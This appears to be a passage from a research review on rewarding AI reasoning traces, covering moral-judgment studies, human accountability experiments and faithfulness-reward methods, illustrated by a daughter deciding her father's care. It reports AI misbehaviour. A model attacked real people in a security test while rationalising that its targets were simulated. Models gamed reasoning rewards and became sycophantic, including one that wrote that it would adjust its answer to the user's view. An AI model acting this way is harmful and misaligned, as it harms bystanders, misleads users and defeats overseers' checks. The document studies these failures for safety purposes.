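| Share who would choose the patient at random | 29.2% | 82.6% |

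The answers on the five-point scale come from scenarios in which Patient B had either stopped or continued the behavior. The other answers come only from scenarios in which B had stopped, and 67.6% of people in those scenarios gave the kidney to Patient A.

The models judged B responsible but favored choosing at random who should get the kidney. This is a reasonable conclusion from their views, because the choice also depends on whether people who contributed to their illness should lose priority, and the models rated that as unfair. Hosseini and colleagues describe the models as internally consistent. The models also found B much less at fault than people did, so they disagreed with people about B's responsibility as well as about who should get the kidney.

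Maloo's rule is to test whether an answer acts on a consideration, not whether it acknowledges it. A rubric that applies this rule too literally would penalize an answer that recognizes B's responsibility and then explains why it shouldn't affect treatment, even though good weighing sometimes gives a reason to set a consideration aside.

The researchers also read the reasoning of five models, though for the two OpenAI models they had only the visible explanation, not the trace. In 279 answers, the model rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these, the text acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. The reasons therefore fit the choice, but the models may not have needed the reasoning to make it. Of the seven models tested with and without thinking, five gave Patient A the kidney at most about 5% of the time in both modes, but thinking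 cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate from 32.8% to 1.7%.

Changing what B knew gives better evidence that the models' choices depend on how much they blame B. When B knew the risks, the models rated B's fault at 3.82 on average and gave the kidney to A in 24.2% of answers. When B had no easy way to find out, those figures fell to 1.45 and 7.5%. People's answers changed much less. The models' judgments of blame therefore seem to influence the allocation somewhat, although B's lack of knowledge could have affected both separately.

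A security test at the UK AI Security Institute provides a clearer example of a model failing to act on a sound judgment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines why an Anthropic model attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repetitions, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned that the targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. That reasoning may have caused the attacks or only served as an excuse for them.

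### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can also make the same recommendation as most people but give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short moral cases and, for 300 of them, also choose reasons from a fixed list. Three people judged each case, and the best three models agreed with the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of cases.

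In one case, a driver claims not to owe a toll because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. The same pattern appeared across the cases about excuses, where people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%) and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57.0%).

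The difference could matter if the driver had borrowed the car with permission. The excuse would then be innocent but still irrelevant to the duty to pay. Someone who asks whether the excuse affects that duty would still reject it, but someone who only asks whether the driver did something wrong might accept it.

Two advisers can give the same advice for different reasons. One might tell a daughter to let her father stay at home after a fall because he has the right to decide, and another because daily carers would keep him safe. If he falls again despite the carers, only the first adviser's reason still holds, so the two would then give different advice.

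People often disagreed with each other, though, so their reasons shouldn't be treated as an answer key. Machidon and colleagues measured how far two sets of chosen principles overlapped, where 0 means no shared principles and 1 means identical sets. On the excuse cases, the overlap was 0.265 between people and 0.235 between people and models. On everyday wrongdoing, the figures were 0.420 and 0.350. Models differed from people only somewhat more than people differed from each other. There were only five annotators, with similar cultural backgrounds, so a broader group might have disagreed more.

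Machidon and colleagues also caution that the chosen reasons aren't evidence of what caused the verdicts. A model could select "morally wrong" as a label for a verdict it reached in some other way.

### Disagreeing with most people is not the same as being wrong

Ding and colleagues compared their models' choices with millions of votes from an online game. They conclude that reasoning makes models more decisive and their explanations more structured, but doesn't always bring their choices closer to common human judgments and can move them further away.

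The paper calls a model more "decisive" when it pulls the lever more often. Reasoning raised this rate by seven percentage points for both a Qwen model (from 59% to 66%) and Gemini, but Qwen's agreement with the public did not improve. The models had to answer yes or no, and leaving the lever alone is also a decision, so the increase shows greater willingness to intervene rather than greater certainty.

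The evidence that reasoning moves models away from majority opinion is also limited. According to the paper, reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet's agreement with the public, but the figures given are 56% without reasoning and 59% with it, an increase, so either the figures or the description must be wrong. With no ethical outlook specified, even the best-matching models agreed with the majority on only 59% of dilemmas.

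The players' votes don't show which choice is right. In one dilemma, players had to say whether they would sacrifice themselves to save five people. About 62% said no, while every model said yes. The question was about what players would do, so many who said no might still think the sacrifice admirable, and some people presumably answered as a joke. In another dilemma the vote was 49% to 51%, so a model that disagreed with the majority would still have agreed with nearly half the players.

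Majorities can also make mistakes when they answer seriously, as the outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's experiments shows. Most people favored Patient A in the kidney scenarios, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus that favoring Patient A is justified.

Wide agreement is still some evidence for a recommendation, especially in a clear case that many people have considered carefully. If nearly everyone thinks the man who leaves the gas on needs more supervision, a model's recommendation to the contrary needs a good reason. But to show that the recommendation is wrong, a critic has to find a false assumption, a neglected consideration or a bad inference. For example, a poll of strangers about the daughter's father might favor the care home only because nobody told them about the new tablet.

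### What rewarding the reasons would change

Rewarding the trace may not change the recommendation much when the reasons in it don't cause the choice. The reward has more influence when the reasons cause a bad choice. If the judge marks down the assumption that falls always get worse, the model may learn to ask what is causing the falls and recommend something better. But a judge that gives credit for principled language might reward a passage about the duty to protect vulnerable people. If that argument leads the model to recommend the care home, training would make both the argument and the bad recommendation more common.

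When a model reaches a sound judgment in its trace but doesn't follow it in its recommendation, the trace may already score highly, which leaves little for a reward on the trace to improve. A developer could also require the recommendation to match the trace's conclusion, but a model can meet that requirement by changing either the recommendation or the conclusion.

Suppose the father can decide for himself, and the model's outputs are divided as follows.

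| Conclusion of the trace | Recommendation | Share of outputs | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His choice should stand | Stay at home | 10% | Yes |
| His choice should stand | Care home | 60% | No |
| His choice should not stand | Care home | 30% | Yes |

The new criterion rewards 40% of outputs, three quarters of which recommend the care home. Training on consistency alone could therefore remove the contradiction mostly by teaching the model to dismiss the father's choice. Rewarding outputs that conclude his choice should stand would counteract this, but someone would first have to establish that this conclusion is right for him.

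## Do people judge better when they must justify how they decided?

Psychologists tested a version of this idea on people long before anyone trained a language model to reason. In a typical experiment, the experimenter tells some participants that they will have to explain their judgments to someone, then checks whether they judge better than the other participants.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) defines accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. People under *process accountability* answer for how they decided, whatever the result, while people under *outcome accountability* answer only for the result. For example, a social worker is accountable for process if her manager reads her case notes, and for outcomes if the manager only counts how many of her clients end up in hospital.

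### When people think harder and when they defend themselves

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research and found that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability is most likely to prompt self-critical thought when people learn about it before they have formed an opinion, and when they don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and about how people decided.

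In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, people wrote down their thoughts on controversial issues, expecting to explain their views to someone else. Those who knew the other person's politics shifted their stated views towards that person's, while those who didn't know considered more sides of the issue. People who had already committed themselves to a position spent most of their effort defending it.

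Suppose the social worker has to explain her advice at a meeting on Friday. If she knows that her manager favors care homes, it is easiest to recommend one. If she doesn't know the manager's view, she needs to prepare for questions about the tablet, the money and the father's wishes. If she has already told the family to choose the care home, she may spend the week collecting reasons for it.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, think much of the apparent success of process accountability in the laboratory arose because most experiments deliberately hid what the evaluators considered a good procedure. Participants therefore had to reason in a way that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually know what their organization considers good procedure and can conform to it, even when it is defective. The experiments may also have treated the process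 group with more respect, because its members could often explain themselves in an interview, while some outcome groups only received a bonus for good results.

*Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 simulation of an advertising meeting, found similar conformity among real agency staff. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

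People may choose what is easy to defend even without a known audience to please. Patil and colleagues cite evidence that process accountability can make people more prone to the *decoy effect*, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. If the daughter looked at a second care home that was more expensive and further away, the first would be easier to justify, although nothing about it or her father had changed.

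Accountability does sometimes reduce bias. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination* describes experiments in which students who were held accountable relied less on their first impressions of other people. In others, students favored their own group less when warned that they would have to justify how they allocated rewards.

### Does justifying the process improve accuracy?

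Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge others' attitudes and state their confidence as probabilities, which makes it possible to measure two parts of accuracy separately. People are well *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. They *discriminate* well if they give higher probabilities to things that are true than to things that aren't. According to the summary in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other, but not overall accuracy. It also made people use irrelevant information more often.

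Hoffmann and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with 254 participants in total. Participants estimated how poisonous a bug was from its legs, antennae, wings and spots, and saw the correct answer after each of 250 practice estimates. One group also had to explain 20 of these estimates, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. In one experiment, the features' effects added up, so weighing each feature worked well. In the other, the effects interacted, so judging a bug by its similarity to remembered bugs worked better.

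Explaining their judgments didn't make people more accurate or change their method in either experiment. It only made them slightly less confident immediately afterwards. People who gave fuller explanations were no more accurate (the correlations were −0.03 and 0.16). However, everyone was also paid for accuracy, and 20 explanations may have been too few to change anyone's habits.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. Most earlier studies instead compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so their process groups may have looked good partly because outcome accountability made the other group's judgments worse.

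The forecasting tournament in Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, had the opposite result. It lasted ten months, whereas most laboratory studies last a single session. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, for how they made them, or for both equally. The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone first took the same 90-minute training, which included advice such as finding out how often similar events had happened before.

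The process score resembled a deliberation rubric scored by human judges. Half of it came from four habits, including how often forecasters updated their predictions and how many links they put in their justifications. The researchers chose habits that had predicted accuracy in the tournament's first three years. For the other half, an average of about 11 trained forecasters rated each justification on how useful it was and how well it applied the training.

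The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*:

$$B=\sum_k (f_k-o_k)^2$$

Here $f_k$ is the probability given to option $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if that option happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75% to the right one of two options scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, while someone who gives 50% to each scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for each group's average forecast and how often a justification led a reader to revise a forecast.

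| Accountable for | Brier score | Readings that led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a question with two options, someone who gives the right one a 63% probability scores 0.277, and someone who gives it 59% scores 0.330. The difference between these groups was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but grew over the season. It was smaller among individual forecasters. Their process group had slightly worse Brier scores than the outcome group but did no differently on a second measure of accuracy, and the group accountable for both did as well as the outcome group.

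In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the training's guidelines more often were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to use them but was the least accurate. Perhaps good forecasters tend to have these habits, but rewarding them does less to make someone a good forecaster than rewarding accuracy does. The same could easily be true of considering stakeholders or checking assumptions.

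Ranking the groups by how persuasive their justifications were would have put them in the reverse order of their accuracy. Still, in every group, 85% of the revisions that the justifications prompted made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the improvements were similar in size across groups. People who make slightly worse forecasts can therefore still write reasons that help others. This is an argument for judging the reasons in an AI's final response separately from its recommendation.

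The outcome group had some advantages. Its members received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while the process group received monthly process scores and no detailed accuracy scores until the end. The process group also had a higher dropout rate. Among forecasters who worked alone, 22% of the process group dropped out, compared with 14% of the outcome group.

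Chang and colleagues also conclude that accountable forecasters did better than unaccountable ones, whose average forecast scored 0.41. That comparison is weak because the unaccountable group received no feedback, and the paper is inconsistent about whether forecasters were randomly assigned to it. The tournament therefore doesn't establish that people forecast better when they must justify their process than when they aren't held accountable at all.

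Task complexity might explain why the results conflict. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found almost no overall difference (0.09 standard deviations in favor of outcome accountability). Outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, and process accountability was better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks.

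The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, even within each group of tasks, yet the published margins of error are about as narrow as if all the experiments had measured the same effect. The division into simple and complex tasks is also debatable, since judging job interviews counted as simple. If the pattern is real, it is discouraging for advice, because the daughter's question is complex and nobody can score the outcome in time.

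### Reasons that make the choice worse

Even without an audience, looking for reasons can change what people choose. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Those who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who just rated them.

In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every feature makes the options look more alike. The second problem resembles trace A's failure to choose between the care home and daily carers.

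Some reasons are also easier to put into words than others. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* gives the example of a car buyer who may find it easier to justify a car by its fuel economy than by its image. In the daughter's case, the risk of another fall is easier to write down than what it would mean to her father to lose his house and his dog, so a written comparison could give that loss too little weight.

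Students needn't like the same jam as experts, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked people how satisfied they were with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analyzed their reasons first were less satisfied with it weeks later. Wilson and colleagues accept that attitudes formed this way may sometimes be better informed. They expect analyzing reasons to change people's attitudes most when they know little about the subject or have inconsistent feelings about it. Many people who ask for advice are in that position.

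Choosing a jam or poster you like is very different from making a decision about someone else's care. The daughter can't tell from a first impression whether a tablet is causing the falls. Written analysis is more useful for questions like that, where the answer depends on facts she hasn't yet considered.

### Do people know what influenced them?

People may also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

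Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. In one of their studies, readers said that certain passages had made a story more moving, although readers found it just as moving without them. People who had never seen the passages predicted the same effect. If explanations come from shared ideas about what is plausible, other people will find them plausible too, whether or not they are true.

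The researchers acknowledge that they looked for situations where people would be wrong, and that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study is about the causes of a decision, not the process of deciding. A shopper could accurately report comparing the texture of each pair without knowing that position had swayed the choice.

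*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) examined people's explanations for choices they hadn't made. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations for real choices, so a judge reading them would have had little basis for telling them apart.

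More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features, and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. People described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring the weights from what they had picked.

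These findings are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues asked about features that people could see and expected to matter, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence nobody would think of. The daughter could probably say how much cost and distance affected her choice between two care homes, but she might not notice that she preferred one because she visited it last.

### What carries over to training a model

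Models can rationalize their answers too, but the human research is more useful for what it suggests about rewards. A policy usually never sees the rubric, so early in training the judge might resemble an audience with unknown views. By the end, the policy is more like someone answering to a manager whose preferences everyone knows, because it has received many thousands of scores, while a process-accountable forecaster received at most about ten monthly scores. Randomly dropping criteria from the rubric makes the judge less predictable, but it doesn't add objections that the rubric's writer never thought of.

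The timing of the decision is also uncertain. Some models' answers settle long before the trace reveals them, even though the trace comes before the recommendation. What the model writes after its answer has settled may be closer to the social worker's week of collecting reasons than to reasoning done before committing to an answer.

The tournament also supports checking accuracy alongside process. Forecasters accountable for both did about as well individually as those accountable for accuracy alone. The successful mathematics and medical trials tied the process reward to correct answers.

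The comparison between people and AI models is limited because their behavior changes for different reasons. People respond to accountability partly because they want to look competent, and Patil and colleagues note that even changing "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain" can alter how people react to the request. Reinforcement training doesn't depend on embarrassment or resentment, so it could succeed where asking people for justifications fails, or it could make a model try much harder to please the judge than any person would.

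Most accountability experiments also test people while they still expect to explain themselves. A trained model gives advice after the scoring has stopped, so the closest human comparison is the final test in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, when nobody had to explain anything. People who had practiced justifying their estimates were no more accurate on that test than those who hadn't.

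## Can the reward be tied to reasoning that changes the advice?

Reasoning can get full marks on a rubric even if the model doesn't use it, so several research groups have tried to reward the connection between the reasoning and the answer instead. They tested this mostly on puzzles, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can easily check whether the answer has changed.

### Rewarding causal importance and sufficiency

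*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* proposes two scores for a reasoning trace. The first measures causal importance. The researchers cut the trace at each token, make the model answer immediately, and record how likely it is to give the answer it eventually gave. If $p_k$ is that probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is the probability after the whole trace, the score is

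$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. In bits, it is 0 when they are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model ends its trace with a 90% chance of recommending a month's trial stay for the father. If the chance was 90% throughout the trace, the score is 0. If it was 50% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second, the divergence is about 0.15 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the score is about 0.07.

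The second score measures sufficiency. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if that model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. For advice, a score of 1 would mean that someone who read only the trace would reach the same recommendation as someone who had also read the daughter's message. The score doesn't depend on whether the policy made that recommendation, so a trace that contains a clear argument for letting the father stay could score 1 even if the policy then recommends the care home.

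Rewarding a small model only for right answers lowered causal importance on 19 of 40 puzzle tasks and sufficiency on 17. The researchers then added one of the two scores to the reward. Adding either score generally raised both, and accuracy matched that of rewarding right answers alone. On tasks where the model started with almost no right answers, the extra reward didn't reliably help, because it carries no information about how to solve the task.

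A model could get a high sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace. To check for this, the researchers also scored the trained models' traces after removing paraphrases of the question. The scores still rose during training, so copying doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Imitating good examples also raised both scores. On eight tasks where they were close to zero, the researchers first had the model imitate a stronger model's traces, without the answers, and then trained it on right answers. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. A developer could try this with traces written by experienced social workers, and imitating them would need no answer key.

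### How models exploited these rewards

Later results were less encouraging. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They compared the two scores above with a new one based on the order of the steps. The table also shows how often the model's trace acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer, and how often the model sycophantically went along with a suggested answer.

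| Training reward | Accuracy on trained puzzles | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2.0% | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Right answers only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Right answers and causal importance | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Right answers and sufficiency | 31.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Right answers and step order | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

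Rewarding causal importance lowered accuracy on the trained puzzles by only two points, which is close to the earlier finding of equal accuracy. On new puzzles the model did worse than before training. Its traces had shrunk to an average of 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 after training on right answers alone, and only 30% of them explicitly derived the answer.

Yu and colleagues explain that a model can raise its score by leaving useful information out of its trace. If the trace contains little information, the model can't reach an answer early, so cutting the trace anywhere changes the result. A trace for the daughter could consist of remarks that the decision is hard and there is a lot to consider, followed by a last line recommending a trial stay. It would score well if no answer was clearly more likely before that line.

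Another reward gives the model credit when its answer changes after mistakes are planted in its trace. Models trained this way explored and corrected themselves less. On one number puzzle, they tried out a calculation in 31% of their steps, compared with 80% after training on right answers alone. An adviser trained like this might stop questioning its assumption that the falls will continue.

Basu and Chakraborty propose deleting a random step from the model's reasoning, then rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalizing it if not. That would penalize a model that gives two good reasons when either one is enough.

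The order-based reward avoids deleting or adding anything. Yu and colleagues shuffle the lines of the trace and measure how much less likely the answer becomes:

$$F=\ell(s)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s^{(j)})$$

Here $s$ is the original trace, each $\tilde s^{(j)}$ is a shuffled version, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the original or shuffled trace. The program uses $F$ to rank only the responses with right answers, so a wrong answer gets no reward for a well-ordered trace.

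This reward gave the best accuracy on new puzzles but also the most sycophancy. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is also more easily influenced by whatever gets into it. A copy of the model from before training calculates $F$, so the score measures how much the order matters to that copy, not to the model being trained.

The order of steps may also matter less in advice than in a calculation. The daughter's adviser could discuss her father's wishes before or after the cost of carers and reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. Rewarding sensitivity to order could favor traces full of phrases such as "given the above", which make no sense when the steps are shuffled.

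### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Another approach is to test whether the trace helps a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on pairs of questions. In one set of experiments, the original question contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the altered question left it out.

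The policy answers both questions. Another model, the simulator, reads the original question with its trace and answer, and predicts the policy's answer to the altered question. The trace counts as faithful if

$$g(x_o,\,r_o,\,y_o,\,x_c)=y_c$$

where $g$ is the simulator, $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ are the original question, trace and answer, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the altered question and the policy's answer to it. A trace therefore has to mention the professor if the professor's opinion changed the answer, and must not claim to have followed it otherwise.

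When a trace fails, the policy rewrites it up to ten times, until the simulator can predict correctly from it. Training then makes successful traces more likely and failed ones less likely. In the experiments with cues, this method reached the same result about five times faster than reinforcement training without rewriting.

Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer on one set of logic questions. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The method also worked on ethics questions, including ones about everyday situations. Across four sets of questions, a combined measure of detections and false alarms improved by 31 to 48 points. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

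Gains were much smaller when the altered question was a more general variation, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Prediction accuracy rose by about two points on the logic questions. On everyday ethics and law, it rose because the policy's answers became easier to predict even without the trace. Rewarding predictability can therefore change the answers instead of the reasoning. As an extreme example, a model that tells every family to choose carers at home would be perfectly predictable.

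The training also didn't carry over well to every kind of influence. On the combined measure, detection of cues in favor of an answer rose from 34 to 72, but detection of cues against an answer rose only from 53 to 57. A model might learn to report that it followed a friend's recommendation of the care home, but not that it followed a friend's warning against it. Training on cues didn't transfer to the general variations either.

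### Checking the cause before scoring the explanation

An ordinary reward model receives only the text, so it can't distinguish a true explanation from one that merely fits the instructions. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave the reward model some evidence about what caused the answer. They told a model not to use certain information in its prompt, then ran the prompt again with that information removed. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used the information before the reward model scored it.

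In one task, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence about a worker and was told not to rely on stereotypes about professions. Before training, 13.7% of its explanations hid the influence of the profession. This rose to 20.0% after training with the larger of two ordinary reward models, but fell to 10.5% after training with the added evidence.

The method worked less well in mathematics, where the forbidden information was a worked solution. Based on the majority of 16 responses to each problem, 27.6% of explanations were unfaithful before training, 39.0% after ordinary training and about 34% after training with the added evidence. When the model gave only its most likely response, the added evidence made the results slightly worse with the larger reward model.

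A developer could remove the daughter's remark that she would like to hear a yes, then check whether the recommendation changes. Removing the mention of her exhaustion would be a mistake, since exhaustion affects how much care she can provide. Someone has to decide before training starts which influences are illegitimate, and the check can't detect any that nobody listed.

One comparison is also too few for advice. If a model recommends the care home 60% of the time with or without the remark, two samples will differ 48% of the time by chance. The developer would need many samples of each version to avoid mistaking chance differences for the remark's influence.

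Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change the update to weaken the direct route from the question to the answer. In their most consistent method, only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the change in the model's parameters. They used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics, then tested it with wrong hints. The model followed the hints about as often as one with standard training, but its traces kept reflecting them, in about 90% of cases on the looser of two measures. With standard training, the hints' influence became harder to see in the traces over time.

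This approach doesn't need altered questions or an extra judge, and accuracy on ordinary problems didn't fall. But it makes a bad influence visible without removing it. A policy could also pass information through its trace by copying out the daughter's message without deliberating.

### The case for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many of these methods are versions of a single objective. Ordinary training scores each response separately, but some faults, such as siding with both people in a conflict, are visible only when comparing responses.

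They propose adding a score for pairs of responses to the ordinary training objective:

$$\max_\theta\Big[\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary objective, $\lambda$ is the weight on consistency, and $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the related questions $x_1$ and $x_2$ are consistent, and −1 if they aren't. For example, consistency can require the answers to match when the questions differ only in the user's opinion, or to change in a particular way when the questions differ in a relevant fact.

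Rewarding consistency is attractive for advice because it often needs no answer key. A judge may be able to tell that two recommendations conflict without knowing which is right. Pres and colleagues also expect that training on many such relations could teach models to be consistent in general, as training on many instructions teaches them to follow new ones. They offer this as a possibility, not an experimental result.

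They acknowledge that someone still has to specify which answers should match, and that a model might score well by saying little, since advice like "Talk it over as a family" is consistent with almost anything. They therefore recommend rewarding helpful, specific answers as well as consistent ones. Too much consistency could also make a model rigid where it should respond to context.

Consistency training can also strengthen a bad habit. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models one of four faults and then applied seven methods that make a model more consistent. The methods reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs but sycophancy in only 25%. One method, which makes the model's internal activations similar for related prompts, lowered reward hacking by an average of 55.2 points and raised sycophancy by 18.8.

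Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a more stable habit than reward hacking. A sycophantic model can praise the user and agree in much the same way on every question, whereas their reward-hacking models used many different tricks. Training for agreement therefore reinforces sycophancy more easily than reward hacking.

These models were sycophantic before the consistency training, so the result is a warning about the starting point more than about every use of the method. The training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models, which hadn't learned to follow instructions, but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. The methods also compared answers across prompts and samples rather than comparing stated reasons with behavior. Still, consistency training could make an adviser that tends to agree with whoever is asking do so more consistently.

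### Why dependence on the reasoning isn't enough

Suppose the model writes in its trace that falls always get worse with age, so the father should move. If an experimenter changes the message to say that he has never fallen, the model recommends staying at home. The reasoning predicts the answer, and the answer depends on it, but the advice is still bad because nobody has asked about the tablet.

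One of Hase and Potts's examples shows the same problem on a smaller question. A woman has eaten the donut her husband was saving for breakfast and asks whether that was really so bad, adding that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, saying the offense was minor. After training, the model wrote in its trace that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

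The new trace is much more useful to someone checking the model for sycophancy, but the woman gets the same answer. Hase and Potts state that their reward doesn't measure whether a piece of evidence is worth relying on.

A response can also be faithful but incorrect. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that plants flawed reasoning and checks what the model does with it, has a category for such responses. It counts a response as unfaithful if the model silently corrects the flaw. For the daughter, a silent correction would be better than a faithful mistake, though an explained correction would be better still.

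### Auditing the care-home advice

One way to audit advice is to change the factor in the question that was decisive according to the model's reasoning, then check whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. Pres and colleagues describe this method for reasoning traces in general. A second test changes a fact that shouldn't matter, to see whether the model simply reacts to any change.

Suppose the daughter adds that a doctor assessed her father last week and found that he understands the risk of another fall and can decide where to live. The model writes in its trace that this finding is decisive, and it recommends daily carers at home. The experimenter writes two new versions of her message, one in which the doctor found that he can't understand the risk or decide for himself, and another that changes only the breed of his dog, from a terrier to a spaniel.

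The experimenter collects 100 recommendations for each message. The table gives invented results for three models. A trial stay counts as a recommendation of the care home.

| What the model does | Original message | Father can't decide | Different dog | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its stated reason | 20% | 70% | 21% | 49 points |
| Keeps its default advice | 20% | 24% | 19% | 3 points |
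| Reacts to almost anything | 20% | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

The last column subtracts the size of the change caused by the dog from the size of the change caused by the father's capacity. With 100 samples of each message and rates near 20%, two results can easily differ by 11 points by chance, so the four-point change in the second row is no evidence that capacity affects that model's advice.

The direction of the change matters as well. If the trace gives the father's ability to decide for himself as the only reason his choice comes first, a recommendation of the care home should become more likely when he loses that ability. A reader should write down this prediction before seeing the new recommendations, as the simulator does in counterfactual simulation training. Sometimes the right prediction is no change, for example when the trace gives a second reason for staying at home, that carers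 would keep him safe even if he couldn't decide.

Rewarding the largest change in advice would be a mistake. The model could learn to recommend a care home for every father who can't decide, including one who would be safe and happier with carers. It could also choose an easy fact to call decisive. If the trace names the father's refusal as the deciding fact, changing the message to say that he is eager to move will alter almost any model's advice, but this would tell us little about how the model weighs his wishes against his safety.

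The model might respond directly to the doctor's finding in the new message, so a test of the written reasoning has to change the reasoning and keep the message the same. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes auditing AI agents this way, by replacing one reasoning step with one that contradicts it and rerunning everything that follows.

If the daughter's message is left unchanged, the altered step would read that her father can't decide for himself. This contradicts the doctor's finding, so a careful model might correct it. An unchanged recommendation would then be a good sign if the model explained the correction, but a sign of deliberation theater if it ignored the contradiction. The two audits therefore test different things, and a developer needs both to find out whether deliberation helps.

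### Rating the recommendation without its reasons

Neither audit shows that the advice is good. To assess that, experts could rate the recommendation with the reasons removed. In the daughter's case, they would read her full message and then a recommendation such as "Arrange carers twice a day, fit an alarm, ask the doctor to review the new tablet, and decide again in three months."

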